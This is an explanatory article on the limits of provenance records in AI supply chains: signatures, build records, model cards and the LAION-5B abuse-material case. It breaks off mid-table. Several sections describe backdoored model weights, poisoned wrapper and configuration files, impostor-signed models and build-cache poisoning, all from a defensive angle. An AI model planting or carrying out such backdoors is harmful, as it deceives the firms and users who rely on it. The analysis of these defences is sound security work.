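# Limits of provenance claims in AI supply chains

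## What provenance records are and what depends on them

The provenance of an AI component is the record of who made it, from what, and by which process. Hardly any organisation builds an AI system alone. An organisation typically takes a model that one company trained on data several others collected, adds software packages from volunteers and vendors, and often runs the result on rented machines. Engineers call this a supply chain, by analogy with the mines, mills and factories behind a physical product. An artifact is any file or bundle that passes along the chain, such as a dataset, a software package or a set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Upstream means nearer to the original source, and downstream means nearer to the final user.

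Provenance records take several forms. A model card, which publishers usually attach to a model, describes the model's origin, training data, uses and limits. Many datasets have a similar card. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains, called an SBOM for software and an AIBOM for AI systems. An attestation is a statement about an artifact or process that an identified party makes and vouches for. It often carries a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key or identity approved the exact bytes signed. An attestation about the party's own conduct is a self-attestation. Together, the records of many artifacts form a lineage, a graph that links each artifact to everything it came from and everything made from it.

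### A firm buys a model

In a hypothetical example, a firm wants software to sort its customers' letters and draft replies, and a supplier offers it a fine-tuned open-weight model. The model is open-weight because its original publisher lets anyone download the weights. The supplier fine-tuned this existing model, called the base model, by training it a little further on examples suited to the task. The parts of this offer are ordinary, and so is the unevenness of the paperwork.

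| Part | Who made it | Record that arrives with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large AI laboratory | Model card, licence, and a digest for each file |
| Web-text dataset | A non-profit research group that collected public web pages | Dataset card naming the source and the filters |
| Dialogue dataset | The supplier | One paragraph in the supplier's model card |
| Adapter | The supplier | The same model card, plus the supplier's signature on the file |
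| Inference library | An open-source project | Version number, list of declared dependencies, and a signed build record |
| Container image | The supplier, on top of a chip maker's image | SBOM and a digest of the image |

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so it changes if the file changes. The inference library is the program that runs the model and returns its answers. Its signed build record comes from a build platform, the automated service that turned the project's source code into a published package. The container image bundles the library, the model and operating-system files so that the firm can run them on its own servers.

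The adapter is specific to AI. The supplier left the base model's billions of numbers unchanged and trained a small extra file that the software loads on top. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that an adapter needs the exact version of the base model it was trained on, and that no dependency list expresses or enforces this requirement. The paper describes a similar problem with container images. A builder may stack several older images and install packages from several sources, and no single list then declares everything inside.

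Three of the six parts come from the supplier, and so do the records for those three.

### Four jobs for the records

Before a system goes live, someone at the firm has to approve or reject each part. A security engineer might reject a library version with a known vulnerability, or a base model from an unidentified publisher. A privacy officer might object to web text from certain sites. Such rules are useful only if the firm can find out which version, publisher and sites it is dealing with.

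Months later, someone may discover a fault upstream, and the firm then has to work out whether it is running the faulty part. Security teams had to do this in 2021 with Log4j, logging software built into many companies' products. Faults in data and models can also spread in ways that a software inventory would not cover. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic inadvertently trained an initial version of its Claude 4 model on false output from Claude 3, and that the new model then reproduced the same falsehoods. Claude 3 had shaped some of the training data, but it was not a component of Claude 4 in the way a package is a component of a program.

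Licence terms can pass along the same routes. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced four language-model releases upstream through public documentation and found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. One chain ran from SmolLM3, a small open model, to a mathematics dataset called FineMath, then to a classifier, and then to Meta's Llama, which has its own licence. Whether that licence places any duty on a user of SmolLM3 is a question for lawyers, but nobody would think to ask it without a record of the chain. In several cases the developers themselves had not known about the dependency. The firm's supplier could be in the same position with its dialogue dataset, if a commercial model generated the dialogues and that model's terms restrict what others may train on its output.

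The law also imposes duties, regardless of what the contract says. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has placed reporting obligations on makers of hardware and software since September 2026, and its main requirements apply from December 2027. Regulators and litigants need the records too, as Hong and colleagues note, because without them it is hard to establish which company in a chain is responsible for a harm.

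Amazon's reports of suspected child sexual abuse material show that a provenance record can exist without reaching the people who need it. US law obliges cloud providers and platforms to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In 2025 Amazon scanned public web content that it had gathered for training, removed what its tools flagged, and filed 1,098,047 reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, complained in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the reports held "very little to almost no information" on where the material came from. The law did not require Amazon to include it. After human review, Amazon withdrew 99.6 per cent of the reports as false positives and gave NCMEC the web addresses for the 4,376 confirmed items, which it could apparently have recovered all along.

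### Four questions about one record

If the firm's engineer checks the adapter and reports that its provenance is fine, the engineer might mean that the file is unchanged, that a known party vouched for it, that the record is complete, or that the record is true. People often confuse these claims, but showing that one is true doesn't establish any of the others.

The easiest question to settle is whether the file is unchanged. The engineer computes a digest from the file that arrived and compares it with the one the supplier published. If they match, nobody altered the file on the way. A model with a hidden fault can still pass this check because, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, a digest authenticates the file but provides no information about the process that produced it.

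The signature ties the file to the holder of a key, as the party vouching for it. The firm then knows whom to ask about the file, and perhaps whom to sue. The signature does not establish whether the holder was careful or honest, or whether the key had been stolen when the file was signed.

Completeness is harder to check, because a record may not show what it leaves out. Stability AI disclosed that it had trained early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on datasets from the German non-profit LAION. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that the model card for a 2024 version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, lists only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". That description may be accurate, but a buyer can't tell from it whether a particular dataset was used. Disclosure also varies widely between fields.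 *Monet* (2026), a survey of image models tailored to harmful services, found that 22,135 models, 92.43 per cent of the sample, disclosed their base model, while 26 disclosed their training datasets in the metadata. This sample is unusual and doesn't show how commercial suppliers in general behave. Still, some model hubs have a structured field for the base model and none for training data, and publishers on any hub tend to fill in the fields they are given.

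A sparse provenance record can make a model look better than a complete one would. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies merely because its developer disclosed little, since their method recovers only declared dependencies, which are a lower bound on the real ones.

A record can also be complete but false. A supplier may name one base model but have used another. The error may be unintentional, since the supplier may have copied an incorrect description from an upstream publisher or written the model card before a last-minute change of dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues found papers that disagreed with the code released alongside them, and released artifacts that differed from the ones used in training. When two official accounts conflict, at least one is wrong, and neither a digest nor a signature can show which.

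Even with good answers to all four questions, the firm still has to decide whether to use the component, because an honest and complete record can describe a dataset that nobody should use.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B was such a dataset, and a fairly well-documented one. It consists of about 5.8 billion links to images, each with a caption and a few computed scores, drawn from a public crawl of the web. LAION published it for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Developers used it in products anyway. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen among those whose makers disclosed training on parts of it.

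In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which used several kinds of matching to search the dataset for child sexual abuse material. Thiel said in an interview that he began with the entries that LAION's filter had scored as most likely to be explicit. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. He then used the confirmed matches to find similar entries elsewhere in the dataset, and scanned those.

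Thiel's search found 1,008 links. About 30 per cent of the links he tried were already dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may well have trained on more. LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with over 16 million fingerprints from child-protection bodies and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit, but it is a limit only on the illegal material those bodies already knew of.

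Dealing with the models was harder. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the Stanford report as recommending the withdrawal, where feasible, of models trained on LAION-5B. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, put a narrower recommendation to Thiel, covering only models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no safety measures applied. Thiel could only estimate that there were "probably thousands" of these. Hobbyists and companies had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on whatever they liked and posted the results, and others had built on those. No software linked the dataset to the models descended from it, so nobody could list the models to withdraw. Nine days after publication, Thiel knew of no model that had been taken down.

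The dataset was hardly easier to recall. LAION had distributed links, and each user had downloaded the images separately, so there was "no central authority" hosting the data, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION took down its own copies and posted a notice urging everyone else to delete or clean theirs, but the notice reached only those who happened to read it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

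Missing records caused only part of the delay. The training data for Stability AI's early Stable Diffusion models was well known in the field, yet an older, lightly filtered version stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for eight months, even though Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for making explicit images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway ML removed it in August 2024, days after a researcher at Berkeley had asked why it was still there; Runway called the removal a planned deprecation. A lineage record would have made no difference to that model, but it would have helped with the thousands of derivatives, because a site willing to act had no dependable way to tell which of its models were affected.

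Tracing lineage in the strict sense, from LAION-5B to its descendants, would also have missed CommonPool, another large image dataset. CommonPool does not descend from LAION-5B, but its makers state that the two overlap substantially because both draw on the same web crawl. To find it, an investigator would have to trace LAION-5B back to that crawl and then look for other datasets drawn from it.

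A later case suggests that the search is still manual. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* concerns NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Anyone could download it from June 2019. The Centre found nearly 680 images in it that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material of minors. To learn who had used the collection, its staff searched academic papers and found more than 250 that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. The count would not include a company that used NudeNet but published no paper.

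### Too much to inspect

Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software a buyer would have to examine directly to avoid depending on provenance records. They listed the roles that software fills in an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers, and chose 48 open-source projects that fill them. They included only projects whose production use they could confirm from a primary source. They then used the standard package managers to identify each project's dependencies.

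The 48 projects declare 4,664 dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, roughly 392 million in all. A builder who chooses these projects therefore also takes on nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code. A reviewer reading a thousand lines every day would need a little over a thousand years to read it all.

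The figure undercounts the code in the stack because it leaves out indirect dependencies for projects written in C and C++, as well as things that no package list mentions, such as graphics drivers. But it overstates how much code the firm with the letter-sorting model would run, because the stack covers every stage of an AI system's life and the firm would use only part of it. Even a twentieth of the total would be about 20 million lines, far more than the firm could read in a purchasing review. So the firm reads a little, scans what its tools can scan, and relies on what other people state about their own work for the rest.

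AI systems also depend on data and other models, which a count of code dependencies leaves out. Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 artifacts, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. They recorded 681 artifacts for the OLMo 3 family alone, which is unusually open.

### Reading code and reading weights

With enough time the firm could read the library, but no amount of time would let it read the adapter in the same sense. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, prompt templates and container images, from trained ones. A symbolic artifact specifies its behaviour in explicit logic. If the inference library contains an instruction to copy each letter to an outside address, a competent programmer who reads that line can tell what it does without running it.

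The adapter is a long table of numbers. Suppose somebody trained it to recommend payment whenever a letter contains a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose. The file has no entry for the phrase or the payment. The behaviour arises when the software combines many of the numbers with the text of a letter, so someone scrolling through them would see nothing out of place. The firm can run the model on test letters, but those tests cover only the letters somebody thought to write. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation and still respond to inputs the attacker picks.

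This distinction is slightly less clear for model files, because some formats carry ordinary program code alongside the weights. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them. Such code can be scanned and read like any other, but a clean scan does not reduce the uncertainty about how the weights behave.

Retraining the adapter would not let the firm check the supplier's claim either. With conventional software, an independent party can sometimes compile the same source code in the same environment and compare digests, and a mismatch exposes tampering. Training is not so exactly repeatable. Parallel processors add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and because a computer rounds after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum. These differences compound over millions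 of updates, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. If the firm obtained both datasets and trained the adapter again, the digests would differ whether or not the supplier had been honest.

For this reason Cesarano and Monperrus call the record that the developer keeps during training the only authoritative account of how a model was made. An engineer who loses the build log of a conventional program can in principle run the build again and get a new one, but a supplier that kept poor notes while training the adapter can't replace the missing records this way, and neither can its customer.

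## What a signed attestation proves and what it leaves open

The supplier's notes may be the only authoritative account of how it trained the adapter, so the firm needs to know at least that the notes and files came from the supplier and that nobody changed them on the way. Digital signatures can establish this if they cover the right files and the firm knows whose signature to look for.

### Signing a folder

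A model usually arrives as a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how to sign one such folder, IBM's small language model Granite 3.2, with the free program model-signing. The program first computes a digest for every file, typically with SHA-256, a standard function that reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same digest.

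The program then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest. The signer signs this short list instead of many gigabytes of weights. The manifest also ties the files in a release together. If a publisher signed each file separately, Red Hat explains, users could mix signed files from different releases. The firm might combine this month's adapter with last year's tokenizer, which divides text into the numbered pieces a model reads, and each file would still pass its own check.

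Next the program places the manifest in a statement that uses in-toto, an open format for claims about software. The statement's subject identifies one or more artifacts by digest, and its predicate is the claim about them. A build platform can use the format to state that it compiled a package from a particular version of the source code, and a testing company could use it to state that a model reached a certain score. Because the subject is a digest, nobody can transfer the statement to another file, so a good test result for last month's adapter will not match this month's.

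A basic model-signing statement lists the files in a folder and their digests. The signer vouches for the folder's contents but asserts nothing about how they were produced.

Finally, the program signs the statement, wraps the statement and signature in an envelope, and adds whatever a verifier needs to check them, such as a certificate. It saves the result as one small file beside the model and leaves the model unchanged. *Sentry* (2025), a research system for authenticating machine-learning artifacts, uses the same layers.

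### Keys, identities and the public log

A supplier can sign with a long-lived private key, which it keeps secret, and give customers the matching public key. Red Hat tells customers to check its signed container images this way, including one that contains a Granite model. The method is old and well understood, but a thief who copies the private key can sign with it until someone notices, and each customer has to find out which public key belongs to which supplier.

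Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. An engineer at the supplier logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub or the company's own login service, which issues a token confirming the login. The signing program generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that binds the key to the engineer's identity. The program signs the statement and discards the private key. A thief would have to take over the engineer's login instead of stealing a stored key.

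A customer may check the signature years after the certificate has expired, and so needs evidence that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid. The program enters the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which records when the entry arrived. Each entry is linked mathematically to the earlier ones, so the operator can't remove or rewrite one without detection.

The log can also help a supplier detect that its account has been stolen. If someone uses the account to sign a model, a public entry appears under the supplier's identity, and a supplier that monitors the log can warn its customers. The log gives no protection against the theft if the supplier never checks it, because the thief's signature verifies like any other.

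### Naming the expected signer

To check the folder, the firm's program recomputes each file's digest and compares the results with the manifest. It then uses the key in the certificate to check the statement's signature, confirms that a recognised authority issued the certificate, and looks for proof of the log entry. In Red Hat's demonstration, the Granite folder passed. The demonstrator then deleted a configuration file, and the program reported a signature mismatch even though every weight was intact.

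A model that the supplier has never seen could pass all of these checks. Anyone with an account at a recognised identity provider can obtain a Sigstore certificate and sign any folder. An impostor could download the supplier's model, plant a backdoor, and sign the result from a personal account, and the signature would be valid. The firm catches the impostor only if it states in advance whose signature it expects. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes two further inputs, the signer's claimed identity and the identity provider. The provider matters because the firm relies on it to have checked who controls the e-mail address in the certificate.

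IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* shows how easily a buyer could skip this step. For Granite versions up to 4.2, IBM tells users to require a particular IBM e-mail address, confirmed by IBM's own login service. From version 5.0, IBM uses a conventional certificate that leads back to a root certificate of DigiCert, a commercial authority. Many other organisations hold certificates from DigiCert, so a chain ending there does not identify IBM as the signer. IBM therefore lists three certificate fingerprints that must appear in the program's output. A user who reads only the success message knows that some holder of a suitable certificate signed the files, but not that IBM did.

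The firm also needs to get the identity it expects from a reliable source outside the downloaded folder, because an impostor who replaces the weights can also rewrite the model card to list a different address. Better sources are the contract or a page on the supplier's website that the firm's engineer reaches without following a link from the download. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* directs customers to fetch NVIDIA's certificate from the company's own service. It also recommends checking the digest of the verification program when installing it, since an attacker who replaced that program could make it report success for anything.

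The base model in the firm's purchase came with a digest for each file but no signature. If the digests are on the same page as the files, the firm can use them to detect a damaged download or a bad copy on another site, but someone who takes over the page can replace both the file and its digest.

A model's name offers even less protection. In a July 2026 podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the engineer Mihai Maruseac pointed out that several accounts on Hugging Face publish models called Llama. One is Meta's. Others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that a familiar name isn't enough reason to trust a model.

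### Build records and the SLSA levels

The inference library came with a different kind of statement, a signed build record. The record's subject is the digest of the finished package, and its predicate identifies the build platform, the source repository, and the settings the platform used. SLSA, the open specification for grading such records, defines levels that differ mainly in how hard a record is to forge.

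| Build level | What it requires | Whom the buyer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package, which need not carry a signature | Whoever wrote the record, and anyone who could have edited it since |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing credentials out of their reach | The platform, and whoever controls any shared build instructions |

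A Level 1 record is useful for finding mistakes and keeping an inventory, but it provides little defence against an attacker, who can write one.

Level 2 offers considerably stronger protection. In an attack called dependency confusion, an attacker registers a package with the same name as one the firm uses internally, hoping that the firm's tools will fetch the wrong one. The attacker can copy the name and even the code, but can't obtain a record in which the platform names the genuine repository as the source. The SLSA project counts this as a protection, and npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, already offers records at this level.

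At Level 2, the developers still control the environment in which the build runs. Many platforms keep a cache of downloaded or partly built components to speed up later builds. If a contributor's test build leaves an altered component in a shared cache, the release build may pick it up. The platform will then sign an accurate record, with the right repository and workflow, for a package that contains the attacker's code. Attackers did this to a group of npm packages in May 2026.

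Level 3 forbids the conditions that made this possible. One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, read secrets such as the platform's signing key, or alter the environment of a later build. The buyer then relies on the platform's design instead of trusting everyone who can start a build. On GitHub, however, developers can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and SLSA notes that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

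As with a signed model, a buyer of software has to state what it expects. For the inference library, the firm's rule should name the project's official repository and the platform that normally builds it. A package from a maintainer's personal copy of the repository might carry a valid Level 3 record. To reject that package, a tool has to apply the firm's rule as well as check that a valid record exists.

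The build levels do not cover the source code. If a developer commits malicious code and the platform compiles it faithfully, the package can still carry a Level 3 record. SLSA version 1.2 has a separate Source Track for evidence about the code's history, such as whether a second person had to review a change. A careful buyer might ask for both kinds of record and for vulnerability scans, but few organisations can check all of that for thousands of indirect dependencies. SLSA addresses this with a summary attestation, in which a verifier examines the underlying records and signs a single verdict. This saves the buyer a great deal of work, but the buyer has to trust the verifier as well.

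None of this applies directly to the adapter. If the supplier trained the adapter on its own machines, no outside platform observed the training, and the supplier signed a self-attestation.

### Adoption of model signing

OpenSSF published version 1.0 of its model-signing program on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) advised developers to sign a model during training and to check the signature whenever the model is uploaded to a hub, chosen for deployment or used to make another model. In June 2025 the group published a specification of the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that programmers could write compatible tools in other languages. Version 1.1 followed in October and added support for keys held on hardware devices. In July 2026 Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon.

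The OMS format can cover a whole folder, including weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, with a single signature. It also has an optional section for further information. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues wrote that they still hoped to add details such as training-data sources and the hardware used. So a buyer shouldn't assume that an OMS signature comes with an account of the training data.

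NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. Some of them originated elsewhere, such as the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that customers check against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA released these files, but not that they match what Meta released. Confirming that would require Meta's own signature or digests.

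Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has tried a more automatic way to sign models. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the uploader uses the ordinary tools, and Kaggle obtains a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name, signs the model, and logs the event. Kaggle then checks the signature and displays the result, but users can repeat the check themselves.

Signing at upload is convenient and solves the problem of impostor accounts, but it doesn't protect the weights before then. If someone replaced them between the end of training and the upload, Kaggle would sign the replacement under the honest uploader's name. Maruseac and Sablotny had identified this weakness in their announcement, noting that model hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers intended during training.

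Evidence on Hugging Face, the largest hub, is older. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 128,338 of its models, using data up to the end of 2023. At that time the site supported signatures only on git commits, the recorded changes to a repository, and had no stated policy on signing. It did not expose its users' public keys, and the researchers had little success finding them elsewhere, so they had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. IBM and some other publishers now distribute OMS signature files with their models, but nobody appears to have published a recent signing rate for Hugging Face as a whole.

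Figures for source code suggest that signing habits spread slowly. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion git commits. Only 224,639 commits, about 0.02 per cent of the signed ones, used the family of signatures that includes Sigstore's. The count includes many years before Sigstore existed, so it understates current use, and it covers source code rather than models. Even so, a buyer who insisted on Sigstore signatures for everything would probably have very little to choose from.

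In July 2026 Maruseac still described automatic signature checks in frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility, and he listed Ollama, which downloads models automatically, among the tools that could add them. For now the firm has to arrange its own check and choose when to run it. If an engineer verifies the folder on the day it arrives and copies it to a shared disk, anyone who can write to that disk can change the model afterwards. The firm can keep the folder in storage that nobody can modify, or verify it again each time the software loads the model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for validating models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns of changes that could break existing checks.

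### A folder with one signed file

Suppose the supplier delivers a folder of three files but has signed only the one that holds the adapter's weights. The other two are the tokenizer and a prompt template, the standard text that the software wraps around each customer's letter before the model reads it. The supplier might have left these unsigned because they are small, or because its staff edit the template often and dislike having to sign again.

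All three files affect the reply. If someone swapped the tokenizer's numbers for "refund" and "invoice", the model would treat each word as the other. Adding a sentence to the template could reproduce the payment backdoor described earlier without changing any weights.

| Change after the supplier signed | Result if only the weights are signed | Result if all three files are signed together |
|---|---|---|
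| Someone alters one number in the weights | Fails | Fails |
| Someone exchanges two entries in the tokenizer | Passes | Fails |
| Someone adds an instruction to the prompt template | Passes | Fails |
| Someone adds a new script to the folder | Passes | Fails |
| Someone substitutes the supplier's previous release, complete with its own signature | Passes | Passes |

Replacing the ordered release with the previous one passes even the stronger check, because everything in the previous release is genuine. An attacker might do this to bring back a fault that the supplier has since fixed. To detect the substitution, the firm has to compare the version or digest it received with the one it ordered.

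A forgotten setting can also result in partial signing. The model-signing program lets a signer exclude certain paths, which can be reasonable. IBM's instructions, for example, exclude git's bookkeeping files. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, later versions of the program record the excluded files in the signature and can skip them automatically during verification. If the supplier excluded the tokenizer and the template, the firm could run verification on the whole folder and receive a success message that applies only to the weights. The engineer should therefore read the list of exclusions as well as the result.

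Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack on such unsigned files. They left the models' weights alone and altered the wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and formats answers, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The planted behaviour required both altered files, so it is harder for a reviewer who examines each file separately to find. The researchers used harmless changes, such as inserting a notice into the model's answer.

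In the main experiment, which tested five models, the altered behaviour appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases before any defence. When Arif and colleagues used Sigstore to sign the weights and packages but not the wrapper and configuration, it still appeared in 75 to 82 per cent. A signature check that skips the altered files cannot block them, so the drop does not show partial protection. The researchers attribute rates below 100 per cent to how software displayed, parsed or filtered the output. On six of seven standard benchmarks, the models' scores moved by less than two percentage points, so a buyer who tested only for accuracy would have seen little wrong.

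Signing and checking the whole bundle stops this attack. The paper presents this as a consequence of how signatures work, not as a measured result, and the reasoning is sound because an altered wrapper no longer matches the signed manifest. However, it assumes the attacker is not the expected signer. If the supplier's own developer planted the wrapper before the supplier signed the bundle, the signature would cover the malicious files too.

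A signature that covers only the adapter also doesn't record which version of the base model the adapter needs. The supplier could solve this by listing the digests of the base model's files in the same signed manifest, so the firm's check would fail if someone paired the adapter with the wrong base.

### Signatures on converted models

Even a signature on the complete folder stops being useful when somebody converts the model. The firm may find the model too large for its servers and look for a quantized version, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. The conversion changes nearly every byte, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own machines typically use quantized files, while signing schemes authenticate the full-precision weights the developer released.

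The party that made the quantized file, often a stranger to the original developer, can sign it, and the signature identifies that party. Liu and Tsai observe that a dishonest converter's signature on a backdoored file is as valid as an honest converter's signature on a faithful conversion, and that no signature connects the converted file to the original. The firm would also need a statement that the file with one digest was made by quantizing the file with the other, and a reason to believe that statement.

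OpenSSF's developers want version 2 of the format to support such statements. Each signature file currently holds a single claim, so a model that has gone through many conversions and tests could come with tens of files.

### Claims inside the envelope

Suppose the supplier signed the entire folder, the firm checked the signature against an identity from the contract, and the build record for the library came from the expected repository and platform. Unless someone has taken over an account or a platform, the firm can rule out an impostor, alteration in transit, and a package from the wrong source. These are common ways to attack a supply chain, and few other checks rule them out with so little effort.

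According to Kainan and Hershman's *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer included every relevant fact or that the claims are correct. Promotional descriptions of signing sometimes blur this distinction. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, users "can check for themselves that these claims are true". Users can verify a file's claimed digest by computing it themselves, but for a claim about training data, the signature lets them check only who made the claim and whether it has been altered.

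The supplier's model card might state that its staff wrote all the dialogues in the second dataset. If the card is in the signed folder, the signature covers that statement, but it would still verify if a commercial model had generated half of the dialogues. The signature does make it hard for the supplier to claim later that the card said something different, so the firm can use a false statement as evidence in a contract dispute. This helps only after someone discovers that the statement is false.

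A signature also doesn't protect against the loss of a whole statement. The envelope exposes any edit to its contents but, as Kainan and Hershman note, does not prevent deletion. If an outside tester issued two signed reports on the adapter, one favourable and one unfavourable, whoever assembled the folder could leave out the unfavourable one, and everything still in the folder would verify. Maruseac described a similar problem in an early proposal for version 2 of OMS, which put each signature on its own line of a shared file, where somebody could delete a line. The firm can list the statements it requires and reject any delivery that lacks one, but it can't list a report that it doesn't know exists.

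## Finding what the records leave out

The firm can't ask for a test report it has never heard of, but it knows that every fine-tuned model started from some base model, learned from some data and went through some processing. It can therefore list what a full record would contain and look for gaps in the supplier's. This comparison needs no special tools and comes before checking whether the entries are true.

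### Reading the supplier's model card

Suppose the card for the letter-sorting model includes the base model's family, a mention of public web text and customer-service dialogues, an Apache-2.0 licence label, and a reported accuracy of 94 per cent. Apache-2.0 allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as anyone who passes the work on keeps the licence text and the authors' notices. Someone skimming the card would find an entry under nearly every heading.

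| Item | What the card gives | What the firm still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The name of a model family | The exact model and its publisher |
| Version | Nothing | The digest of the base model that the supplier used in training |
| Training datasets | Public web text and customer-service dialogues | The name and version of the web-text dataset, and who or what wrote the dialogues |
| Licences | Apache-2.0 for the adapter | The terms of the base model and of both datasets |
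| Processing | "Fine-tuned" | Any filtering, merging or compression, and the order of the steps |
| Evaluation | 94 per cent accuracy | The test letters, the version tested, and whether any test letters were also in the training data |

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The web-text dataset already has its own card, which the firm can look up once the supplier names the dataset. The dialogue dataset has no card anywhere, so only the supplier can fill that gap.

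The processing entry is easy to overlook. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit. The name indicates two processing steps: distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and compression of the weights to four bits each. A record with room for only one processing method would have to omit one of them. The order matters too, because a test score from before the compression may not hold for the compressed model. If the supplier measured its 94 per cent on an uncompressed version and delivered a compressed one, the figure is for a different model from the one the firm received.

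### How many publishers fill in the fields

The supplier's card would be better than most on Hugging Face. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the site as of 8 August 2025 for their licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, published in February 2026. The metadata listed training datasets for 136,890 models (7.1 per cent) and a base model for 568,496 (29.6 per cent).

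The base-model figure is not a disclosure rate, because a laboratory that trains a model from scratch has no base model to name and rightly leaves the field blank. The disclosure rate would be the share of derived models that name their base, but the metadata doesn't show how many models are derived. If half the models on the site were derived from another model, 59 per cent of those would have named it. If nine in ten were, the rate would be 33 per cent.

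The dataset figure is closer to a disclosure rate, since every trained model has training data, but it also depends on which models are counted. More than nine in ten models on the site had no likes from users, and many of these are probably experiments that nobody else was meant to use. When Jewitt and colleagues kept only models with at least one like, plus their ancestors, they could link 39,942 of 152,246 to a dataset, or about 26 per cent.

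A publisher may also describe the data in the text of the model card and leave the structured field empty. That can explain only some of the blanks, because many models have no card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67.04 per cent of 1.86 million models, and the median card was 238 words long. They also found that the cards of fine-tuned versions tend to be shorter than those of the models they came from and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A buyer at the end of a chain is therefore likely to find less documentation than the developers upstream had.

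Even when a model's metadata names a dataset, a reader may not find a page for it. The licence audit collected 12,514 different dataset references from model metadata and could match 10,193 of them to a dataset on Hugging Face, leaving almost a fifth unmatched.

### Valid bills of materials with little in them

An AIBOM is supposed to gather such details in one place. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how complete automatically generated AIBOMs are. They took a snapshot of 2,942,466 models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran a free generator from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security tools and guidance. The generator reads a model's public page and writes what it finds in CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials.

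| Field | Share of the 97,940 bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| Format name, format version, serial number and document version | 100% |
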